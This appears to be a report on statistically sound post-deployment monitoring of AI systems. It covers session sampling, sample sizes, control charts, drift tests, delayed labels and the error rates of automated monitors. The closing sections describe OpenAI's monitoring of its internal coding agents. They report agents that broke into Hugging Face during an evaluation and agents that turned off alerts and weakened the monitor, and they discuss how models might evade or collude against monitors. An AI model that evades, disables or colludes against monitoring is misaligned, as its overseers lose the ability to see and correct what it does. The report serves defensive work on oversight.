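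Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard for their developers to monitor. A hospital that runs such a model on its own servers can log every session, but the developer sees none of them. Software that runs on a phone or inside a machine is also hard to monitor, and Naveed and colleagues found only one source on monitoring in such settings.

Sessions can also be deleted after they are logged. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* asks agencies to ensure that an authorised user can completely delete data given to the model or generated by it. This protects users, but it also removes sessions from the sampling frame, and people may be more likely to delete a conversation that went badly. Sessions that crash can also be missing if the software writes its log only when a session finishes.

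A simple calculation shows how much a gap in the log could affect a prevalence estimate. Let *g* be the share of sessions missing from the log and *p* the prevalence of a problem in the logged sessions. The overall prevalence is (1 − *g*) × *p* if no missing session has the problem, and (1 − *g*) × *p* + *g* if every missing session has it. If 10% of sessions are missing and 1% of the logged ones contain a certain error, the true prevalence could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%.

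If 0.1% of sessions are missing from the log, the estimate for a common error hardly changes, since a 1% rate becomes at most 1.1%. The gap matters much more for a rare error. If a problem appears in 1 of every 100,000 logged sessions, the missing sessions could contain a hundred times as many cases as the log does. Both figures assume that every missing session has the error, which is extreme but can't be ruled out from the log alone.

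A deployer can measure the gap between its log and actual use by comparing the log with an independent count. If the developer's invoice covers 1,040,000 requests and the log contains 1,000,000, nearly 4% are missing. An anonymous survey can give a rough idea of how much work staff do on personal accounts. The deployer should report the estimated gap beside every failure rate.

### Choosing which sessions to read

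A small deployer may not have to sample. If a firm's chatbot handles 400 sessions a month and each takes five minutes to read, one person can read them all in about 33 hours. A larger deployer needs software to cover every session. Full coverage removes sampling error and catches rare events that are in the log, but the results still depend on how accurately each session is judged. A deployer that uses an automated monitor has to allow for the monitor's errors, which the next section covers.

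Simple random sampling gives every logged session the same chance of selection and is the best way to estimate how common a problem is overall. A computer should draw the sample, because if a reviewer takes the first 200 sessions from Monday morning, they may not represent the rest of the week.

Naveed and colleagues list the right amount of production traffic to sample as an open problem. For estimating a failure rate, however, the share of traffic is nearly irrelevant as long as it is small. The number of sessions read determines the precision. To estimate a rate near 2% to within half a percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, a deployer needs

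*n* = 0.02 × 0.98 × (1.96 ÷ 0.005)² ≈ 3,000 sessions.

The answer is the same whether the service handles a million sessions a month or a hundred million.

Simple random sampling does poorly with small but important groups. Suppose an insurer's agent handles a million claims a month, of which 10,000 involve large payments. A random sample of 3,000 claims will contain only about 30 large payments. Even if the agent mishandles 6% of all large payments, there is a 16% chance that the sample will include none of these mistakes.

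Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the sessions into groups and drawing a random sample from each. The insurer could read 1,500 large claims and 1,500 ordinary ones. It would pay for this with a margin of error about 1.4 times as wide for ordinary claims, because it would read half as many. It also has to weight the results. Suppose reviewers find 90 failures among the large claims (6%) and 15 among the ordinary ones (1%). Adding them together gives 105 failures in 3,000 sessions, or 3.5%, but large claims make up half the sample and only 1% of the work. The correct overall rate is

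0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 6% = 1.05%.

The log should record each session's chance of selection. Sessions should be grouped by facts known before anyone reads them, such as the payment size, the customer's language or the tools available.

A deployer can also read extra sessions when something changes, such as the model, the system prompt or the users, because new faults are most likely then. But finding out whether the change made failures more common takes many sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a deployer needs about 2,300 sessions from before the change and 2,300 from after it.

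Samples taken after a change can't be used to estimate the failure rate for the whole year, since they come from unusual weeks. They also miss any change that nobody noticed, such as a new kind of question from users. A regular random sample addresses both problems and provides a failure rate from before each change for comparison. The deployer can also set the extra sampling to start automatically when a new model version appears in the log, in case nobody reads the developer's announcement.

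### How many sessions to read

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no instance of some problem. The problem may still exist. If its true prevalence is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 sessions, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. A service with a million sessions a month could therefore have up to 1,000 cases a month and still pass this check.

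The rule holds only if reviewers recognise the problem whenever they see it. If they notice only half the cases, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The rule also applies only to a single system. If a deployer reads 3,000 sessions every month for a year and finds nothing, the total of 36,000 sessions lowers the bound to about 0.008%, but only if the system stayed the same all year. When the deployer switches to a new model, the count should start again.

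The same formula shows how many sessions a deployer must read to find something rare. For an event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000 sessions.

Reading 300,000 sessions at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 people working full time for a year. Human readers can't realistically find problems this rare by random sampling, even though a large service may produce several a day. The deployer has to use software to search all the sessions, read more sessions where the problem is most likely, or rely partly on incident reports.

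#### Sessions from the same customer

These calculations treat sessions as independent, but one customer's sessions often resemble each other. If a customer stores dates in an unusual format, the same fault may appear every time that customer uses the agent, so the twentieth session adds less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which is the factor by which the similarity inflates the variance of an estimate:

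design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of sessions read per customer and *ρ* is the correlation between sessions from the same customer, where 0 means they are no more alike than sessions from different customers and 1 means they all succeed or fail together. Suppose reviewers read 20 sessions from each of 150 customers, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 3,000 sessions carry as much information as about 1,030 independent ones (3,000 ÷ 2.9). If reviewers find no problems, the upper bound is roughly 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

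Deployers can reduce this problem by reading fewer sessions from each customer and including more customers. With two sessions from each of 1,500 customers, the design effect is 1.1, so the same total of 3,000 sessions is equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed for this example, and each deployer can estimate its own value from sessions it has already read.

A simple random draw from the whole log largely avoids the problem of correlated sessions when the aim is to describe that month's sessions. The correlation matters again when the deployer wants to predict how the system will work for new customers. A deployer with 150 customers has only 150 examples of how customers differ, however many sessions it reads.

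### How often to read

A failure rate varies from week to week even if nothing has changed. A control chart, a tool that factories have long used to monitor production, helps a deployer decide when a rise is too large to attribute to chance. The deployer plots the failure rate for each period and investigates if it crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the normal rate.

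Suppose the normal failure rate is 1% and reviewers read 500 random sessions a week. The upper limit is

0.01 + 3 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500) = 0.0233.

This limit equals 11.7 failures in 500 sessions, so 12 or more failures set off the alarm. If the true failure rate doubles to 2%, reviewers will find an average of 10 failures a week, which is below the limit. The binomial distribution gives a 30% chance of 12 or more in any one week, so the average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3 weeks.

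With 2,000 sessions a week, the limit falls to 1.67%, and 34 failures set off the alarm. At a true rate of 2%, reviewers will find an average of 40 failures a week. The chance of finding 34 or more in any given week is 85%, so the average wait for an alarm is only 1.2 weeks. The table also covers a smaller deterioration, from 1% to 1.5%, and the false alarms that occur when the rate stays at 1%.

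| Sessions read each week | Failures that set off the alarm | Average wait if the rate rises to 2% | Average wait if the rate rises to 1.5% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 3.3 weeks | 13 weeks | About 190 weeks |
| 2,000 | 34 | 1.2 weeks | 3.9 weeks | About 390 weeks |

These figures assume that the failure rate jumps at the start of a week and stays at its new level, that sessions are independent, and that reviewers judge them correctly. They also assume that the deployer knows the normal rate exactly, which it never does. If it found 100 failures in its first 10,000 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2%. At 1.2%, reading 500 sessions a week would give a false alarm about once a year instead of once in nearly four years.

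Similarity among sessions from the same customer makes false alarms even more frequent. If the 500 weekly sessions came from 25 customers, with 20 sessions each and the same correlation of 0.1, a false alarm would occur about every six months. The deployer should then widen the limits or, preferably, read sessions from more customers.

For a fixed amount of reading, a deployer can detect a large deterioration sooner by reading smaller samples more often. If the failure rate doubled just after a reading, a deployer reading 500 sessions every week would detect the change in 3.3 weeks on average, compared with 4.7 weeks for one reading 2,000 sessions every four weeks. Frequent reading also keeps reviewers familiar with the system.

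How often to read sessions depends on how much harm can build up before the alarm. Suppose a service handles 50,000 sessions a week and its failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, which adds 500 failures a week. If the deployer reads 500 sessions a week, about 1,650 additional failures will occur before the alarm. Reading 2,000 a week reduces that to about 590, but takes another 125 hours a week at five minutes a session. That is probably too expensive if the failures are clumsy sentences. If a failure is a wrong dose of medicine, even 590 are too many, and the deployer needs checks that act before the harm occurs.

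No single schedule would suit every system. Naveed and colleagues found scheduled monitoring, real-time monitoring and combinations of the two, and they caution against treating one as more mature than another. They suggest choosing based on how soon evidence arrives, how severe failures are, what monitoring costs and how much judgement it requires. For a chatbot, it might be sensible to run automatic counts all day, read a random sample every week and read extra cases after each change.

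A three-sigma chart is slow to detect small changes because it tests each week separately. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the weekly excess over a reference value, so several slightly bad weeks can together set off an alarm. For example, if the reference value is 6 failures and reviewers find 8, 7, 9 and 8 in successive weeks, no week reaches the three-sigma limit of 12, but the running total of the excess is 2, 3, 6 and then 8. The deployer can set the alarm level by simulating many weeks at the normal failure rate and seeing how often false alarms occur. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs to medical AI.

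The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 37* advises agencies to define in advance the alert thresholds, the severity levels, who receives alerts and how. Setting the threshold in advance also stops a team from deciding after a bad week that 12 failures is acceptable.

### When the right answers arrive late or never

A control chart for failures requires someone to know which sessions failed. A reviewer can often judge a chatbot's answer on the spot, but nobody can immediately say whether a borrower will repay a loan. Dolin and colleagues write that in medicine, labels (the correct answers for each case) are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. They also cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after deployment.

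Whether a deployer can manage without labels depends on what has changed. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift, where *x* is the input and *y* the correct answer:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. People may start asking a tax chatbot about a new subject.
- In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the cases behind each answer look the same as before. Flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms.
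- In concept drift, the correct answer to the same input changes, as when a new tax law makes old answers wrong.

Software can detect covariate shift without labels because the log contains all the inputs. Pure concept drift doesn't change the inputs, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites earlier work stating that only changes in the inputs can be detected without labels. Concept drift was also the property monitored least in Naveed and colleagues' review, where only two of the 94 sources covered it.

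#### Testing the inputs

Input tests can also flag differences that don't matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers, such as the lengths of users' questions in two different months. For each length, it calculates the share of each month's questions that are no longer than that, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With 500 questions in each month, the gap has to exceed about 8.6 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With a million in each month, 0.2 points is enough, and a difference that small rarely matters. *Label-Free Detection* cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

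Small samples cause trouble for a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin now (*a*) with the share in a reference period (*e*):

PSI = the sum over all bins of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*).

Companies often treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a warning. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset about personal income with 14 input features. Every daily batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records it gave one on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, with 200 on fewer than 2, and with 300 or more on almost none.

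The formula explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 ÷ *n* per feature for *n* records. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the alarm level, and chance can push any of the 14 features over it. A deployer with 50 sessions a day should therefore calculate PSI weekly instead of daily, or use another measure. The cut-off of 200 comes from one dataset and one setting of the measure, so a deployer should test its own detector on ordinary past data before turning on alerts.

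A lack of alarms is not a reliable sign of quality either. In the same experiment, a detector called maximum mean discrepancy gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the drift that Singh deliberately added. The KS test did best overall, detecting the largest changes on up to 90% of days.

Checking many measures produces more false alarms. If a deployer tests 14 unrelated features every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 51%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh concludes that the correction sharply reduces false alarms but makes real drift harder to detect. The loss of sensitivity follows from the mathematics. The experiment is poor evidence for the reduction in false alarms, however, because the detailed results show the same number of them with and without the correction.

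Dolin and colleagues propose to test for a change in the data and then, separately, for a loss of performance. The performance test asks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, *τ*:

accuracy before − accuracy now > *τ*.

In a hospital, *τ* should be the smallest fall in performance that would matter clinically. This prevents a tiny but statistically significant difference from setting off an alarm, and gives staff a reason to act when an alarm occurs. Another proposed test checks whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups of patients, which an average can hide. However, the performance tests need labels.

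#### Working with few or late labels

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable warning. A monitor with immediate labels raised the alarm soon after the decline began. Delaying the labels by a week postponed the alarm by several simulation steps, and with delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the simulation ended before the alarm came. The data were artificial, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible, not how often it happens.

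Any delay in getting labels adds directly to the time a control chart takes to raise an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly observe fraud models for 120 days or more. If every label took 120 days to arrive, the deployer that reads 500 cases a week would wait about 17 weeks for the labels and another 3.3 weeks for the alarm.

A deployer can avoid the wait by estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives 100 predictions a 90% chance of being right, about 90 should be right, provided its confidence has been accurate in the past. *Evidence Sufficiency* warns that this fails under concept drift, because the model remains as confident as before while more of its answers are wrong. The estimate is then usually too high and falsely reassures the deployer.

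Another option is a surrogate label, which arrives sooner and tends to agree with the real one. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using 30-day hospital readmission in place of 90-day readmission. They also mention billing codes, but warn that surrogates can be noisy and become less reliable over time. Checking Epic's first sepsis model against billing codes would probably have missed the model's main weakness, because it was trained on the same codes.

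A deployer can also pay experts to label a few cases quickly. Dolin and colleagues discuss active labelling, in which software picks the most informative cases, often those where the model is least certain. This can reveal a decline in performance with fewer labels. But the failure rate among the hardest cases differs from the overall rate, so some of the labelling budget should go to randomly chosen cases.

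Even a small random sample is useful if the deployer analyses it properly. Deployers often run an ordinary 5% test every week and act on the first significant result, but over 20 independent weekly tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a small random sample of delayed labels to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate that remains valid however often the deployer checks it. Its controller then selects a response within a fixed budget. In tests with delayed labels, this led to fewer safety violations and faster recovery than only raising alarms or retraining on a schedule.

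Some labels never arrive because the system's own action prevents them. When a bank blocks a payment as fraudulent, it may never learn whether the payment was genuine. Naveed and colleagues list this as one reason correct answers are unavailable. From the payments it allowed, the bank can count the frauds it missed but not the genuine payments it blocked. To find those, it could ask investigators to check a random sample of blocked payments, or let a few low-value ones through at random and see whether they turn out to be fraudulent.

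The evidence for all these methods comes mostly from systems that predict or classify. Dolin and colleagues exclude large language models, which raise further difficulties such as invented facts. There are many commercial tools for monitoring such models, but of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. For a chatbot or agent, the most dependable label is therefore still likely to be the judgement of a competent person who has read a randomly chosen session.

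## Judging the cases: automated monitors and human reviewers

People can't read a million sessions, so large deployers usually judge them in two stages. An automated monitor reads every session, or a large sample, and flags those that look wrong. People then read the flagged sessions and a random share of the unflagged ones, which are the only direct evidence of what the monitor misses. Naveed and colleagues found a similar split in their review, with software doing most of the detecting and people still doing much of the investigating and responding.

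The monitor is often a large language model with written instructions for judging a session, but simpler software can do better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared the two at finding false successes, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. On the tau2-bench benchmark, a small classifier based mainly on word frequencies found 72% of the false successes by flagging 10% of sessions. The strongest language model found 13% with the same number of flags. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so people still had to check them. Such a classifier also has to learn from labelled examples, which a deployer would need to produce from its own sessions.

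### The coding scheme

Reviewers and the monitor both need a coding scheme, which is a list of the problems to look for. Each entry should have a definition, a severity level, the evidence required and a few examples, including a borderline one. For a refund agent, "wrong amount" might mean any payment that differs by more than a dollar from the amount the policy specifies, with the payment record as evidence. Without such a rule, one reviewer will code a ten-cent rounding error as a failure and another will ignore it.

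When a monitor's scoring scheme lacks a category for a problem, the problem can stay hidden even if the monitor has picked it up. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for South-East Asian brands. The agent's built-in monitor, a language model, scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Reviewers read the full transcripts and confirmed 30 recurring problems. Half of these were in categories that the monitor's scheme lacked, such as keeping track of the customer's cart or handling an allergy.

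The monitor could also add free-text notes. In 220 conversations, 114 of these notes described a fault in the cart or the order confirmation step, and the monitor scored 113 of them under "brand voice". One customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming an order, and the monitor scored that under brand voice too.

None of the notes had any effect, because the pass-or-fail check at the end responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch, the check passed all 100 conversations, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A deployer should therefore test the whole route from the monitor to a person, for instance by planting a session with a known fault and seeing whether it reaches anyone. The study covers a single product, and software generated the customers' messages, so other deployers should not expect the same percentages.

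The monitor did better with faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than with faults that involved several messages. For example, a reader can notice that an agent has confirmed the wrong order only by comparing the confirmation with the customer's earlier request. The monitor's instructions should therefore require it to judge the whole session.

A scheme can't list every problem in advance, so it needs an "other" code with space for a description, and somebody has to read the descriptions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an approach at OpenAI in which models search users' responses for signs of unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. A user who writes "I didn't ask you to delete that" has pointed to a problem whether or not the scheme has a code for it. But users respond only to what they notice, a weakness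 this method shares with incident reports.

It also helps to record the likely cause of each miss, because a better model won't fix misses caused by an ambiguous policy. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking content quality, sorts missed cases by causes such as a badly calibrated score, a model that misperceived the content, or an ambiguous policy.

### Training reviewers and measuring their agreement

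New reviewers can start by coding the same few dozen practice sessions separately and then comparing their answers. Once live work begins, two reviewers should independently code a share of the sessions, perhaps one in ten, so that the deployer can measure how often they agree.

For rare problems, the simple percentage of agreement is misleading. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 200 sessions.

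| | Reviewer B: problem | Reviewer B: no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: problem | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer A: no problem | 6 | 184 |

They agree on 188 of 200 sessions, or 94%. But each reviewer found a problem in only 5% of sessions, so they would have agreed on about 90.5% by chance (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

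*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

That level of agreement is poor for reviewers whose codes will serve as the correct answers. At least one reviewer saw a problem in 16 of the sessions, and they agreed on four of those. Kappa also tends to fall as a problem becomes rarer, even if the reviewers are just as careful, so the deployer should report the table along with kappa.

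Reviewers should not see the monitor's verdict before they record their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form displayed the automated verdict, which makes reviewers more likely to agree with it and makes the monitor look more accurate than it is. One remedy is to mix flagged and unflagged sessions in a single queue without marking which is which. Urgent alerts have to skip the queue, but a second reviewer can label them later without seeing the verdict.

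Reviewers should also meet regularly to correct miscoded cases, as airlines do before they analyse LOSA data. Someone who knows the written policy and someone who knows the system should attend. If a reviewer misapplied a definition, the group corrects the code. If the definition was unclear, the group rewrites it and recodes a sample of older sessions, because the new definition alone could change the failure rate. The group should keep the original codes for measuring agreement between reviewers, since agreement calculated after a discussion will nearly always look excellent.

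Miscoding can account for a large share of apparent failures. In a spot check described in *PinSieve*, reviewers flagged 7.8% of a model's written explanations as unfaithful, and 44.4% of the flagged cases appeared to be labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each of the 147 suspected problems in their largest batch, and 85 survived. This method is good at removing false findings, but it can only lower the count. A deployer that wants an accurate rate should also have someone challenge a sample of the "no problem" codes just as hard.

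### What monitor errors do to a million sessions

As with the sepsis alerts, most flags are false when the problem is rare, even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a month, 0.1% of them contain the problem, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It would correctly flag 900 sessions and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 92% of its flags would be false.

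| | Problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are real, or 8%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this share, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value. With *p* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, it is

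share of flags that are real = (*Se* × *p*) ÷ [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)].

The classifier for false successes did much better, and half of its flags were correct. This was largely because false successes were common in its test, where the published figures imply they made up about 7% of sessions.

Reading all 10,890 flags at five minutes each would take about 910 hours. Raising the monitor's specificity to 99.9% would cut the flags to 1,899, of which 47% would be real. Raising its sensitivity to 99% instead would find 90 more problems, but only 9% of the flags would be real. If the deployer can't improve the monitor, it can have people read a random 1,000 of the flags in about 83 hours. From that sample, it could estimate that between roughly 710 and 1,090 of all the flags are real, which is precise enough for many purposes. But most of the real problems would go unread, so sampling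 works only if the aim is to estimate a rate, not to repair each case.

#### The problems that the monitor misses

The deployer doesn't know that the monitor missed 100 problems. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find no problems. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions, or about 990, could still contain the problem. The monitor would then have caught 900 of 1,890 problems, so its sensitivity could be as low as 48%.

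If the monitor is as good as assumed, there are 100 misses among the 989,110 unflagged sessions, and a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. A sample with no misses therefore can't show whether the monitor catches nine problems in ten or about half.

If the monitor gives scores, a deployer can narrow this range by reading more of the sessions that were almost flagged and weighting the results as in any stratified sample. The deployer can also plant sessions with known problems. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100, its sensitivity to problems of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This test is weaker because whoever writes the planted sessions will tend to include faults that people already know about.

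### Correcting a measured rate

If the deployer knows how often its monitor errs, it can work back from the share of sessions flagged to the true prevalence. Let *m* be the share flagged. It consists of the real problems that the monitor catches and the false alarms:

*m* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out the derivation. In the million-session example, *m* is 1.089%, and the formula returns the right answer:

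(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for language models that judge other models. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, cases for which people have supplied the right answers, and adds a confidence interval.

The correction can be very inaccurate when the problem is rare. If the true specificity was 99% but the deployer thought it was 99.1%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.21%, about double the truth. If the deployer thought it was 98.9%, the result would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 problem-free sessions with reliable labels, and few deployers have that many.

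Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, wrote about COVID-19 surveys that the estimator often gives negative rates and that it treats sensitivity and specificity as known, when researchers always have to estimate them. Both problems also occur with AI monitors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one set of films was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

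Calibration sets are often too small even when the problem is common. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction reduced this to 3.2 points, but with only 48 calibration cases per condition, the uncertainty ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so it was unclear which condition had the higher rate. In another comparison in the paper, changing seven of 600 labels would have removed the difference.

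The formula is also useless if the monitor can't tell good sessions from bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable as the denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, approaches zero. In an extreme case, the ordering agent's pass-or-fail check flagged nothing in 100 conversations. Zhang and colleagues note that no correction can recover a rate from a monitor that never flags anything.

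*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method that starts from people's judgements and uses the monitor only to adjust them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

the reviewers' rate in the sample + (the monitor's rate in all sessions − the monitor's rate in the sample).

Suppose reviewers find problems in 2.0% of a random sample, and the monitor flags 3.0% of the sample and 3.5% of all sessions. The sample probably contained too few problems, so the 0.5-point difference is added to the reviewers' figure, which raises the estimate to 2.5%. This method doesn't require a separate figure for sensitivity or specificity, but the sample has to come from the system that the deployer is measuring. An existing calibration for the Rogan–Gladen formula can in principle be reused for a new system if the monitor makes errors at the same rates on both.

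For a rare problem, a direct count is often more useful than a formula. If reviewers read all the flags and find 900 real problems, and a sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions is consistent with up to 990 more among all unflagged sessions, the prevalence is between 0.09% and 0.19%. That range is wide, but the estimate requires only one assumption about errors, which is that the reviewers are right.

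### When the monitor shares the system's blind spots

A second monitor appears to offer a cheap way of finding out what the first one misses. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches, and the same arithmetic works for problems:

estimated total = (found by monitor A × found by monitor B) ÷ found by both.

If monitor A finds 900 problems, monitor B finds 800 and they share 720, the estimated total is 1,000. This assumes that B is no more likely to catch a problem that A caught than one that A missed. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 problems, both monitors miss the same 100, and A catches everything B finds. They then share 800, and the estimate is 900, which leaves out the 100 problems both missed. Two monitors built on the same model are likely to underestimate the total in this way.

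There is little direct evidence on shared blind spots. Earlier research found that language models can recognise their own output and tend to favour it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the monitor came from the same vendor as one of the four systems it judged, and on the relevant data it was slightly stricter with that system. The difference was one item out of 14, which is too small to support a conclusion either way.

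### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

The largest published example of two-stage review comes from OpenAI, which uses a model to monitor its employees' coding agents. In March 2026, the company said the monitor covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most capable models, and it had access to everything the agent saw and did, including the chain of thought. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

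Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, OpenAI counted about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or at most one per 10,000 sessions. Many of these came from deliberate tests. OpenAI counted no alerts at the highest severity and reported no real case of sabotage or scheming. The rate of misbehaviour could be much higher than the rate of alerts if the monitor misses many cases.

OpenAI's evidence for the monitor's sensitivity was that it had flagged every case employees independently reported, as well as others. A critic objected in the public discussion of the system that this is a weak test. The objection is a good one, because employees report only what they notice. If they had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all 20, its sensitivity would probably be at least 86%, but only for misbehaviour obvious enough for a busy programmer to spot. The critic also asked how the monitor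 would handle attempts designed to evade it.

The OpenAI researcher who had presented the work replied that a model would first have to think of such an attempt. The monitor should detect the planning, he said, because the models' reasoning was still readable and they seemed unable to control it. He added that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority. His reply depends on reasoning staying readable, which a later section examines. It also doesn't show that the monitor catches ordinary mistakes, which an agent makes without planning.

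Another critic asked why a scheming model would report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He still favoured the most capable models as monitors, partly because the misbehaviour seen so far came mainly from models trying too hard to complete the task. He also said that OpenAI checked every session several times with different monitors, including older models. This is a sensible precaution, but older models from the same company may miss some of the same problems as the newer model.

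#### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had taken actions that pre-release tests had not anticipated, and some sequences of acceptable steps had led to outcomes that nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. OpenAI acknowledged that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. After these tests, it restored limited access.

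That same month, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

Outside researchers later found gaps in coverage as well. METR, an AI safety research group, tested the monitoring system with Redwood Research over three weeks in July and August. They estimated that the system was set up to monitor only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Diario TI adds that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. These figures cover a different period and partly different traffic from the 99.9% reported in March, so they don't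 prove that figure wrong, but they show why a coverage figure should come with an exact description of the sessions counted. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one, but the outside researchers have not evaluated the changes.

Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI had also found agents weakening its monitoring during two internal coding tasks.

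On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described an expanded system with four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the first three. Lightweight classifiers screen the model's internal activity, a reviewing model reads the sessions they flag, and an investigating agent examines the suspicious ones in detail. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers do not flag. Internal coding traffic goes straight to the reviewing model. Diario TI reports that in the fourth layer, used for sensitive work, software compares the session with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

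The random 5% sample follows the principle of two-stage review, but a model reads it instead of a person. The sample can therefore reveal cases that the classifiers miss, but not those the reviewing model fails to catch.

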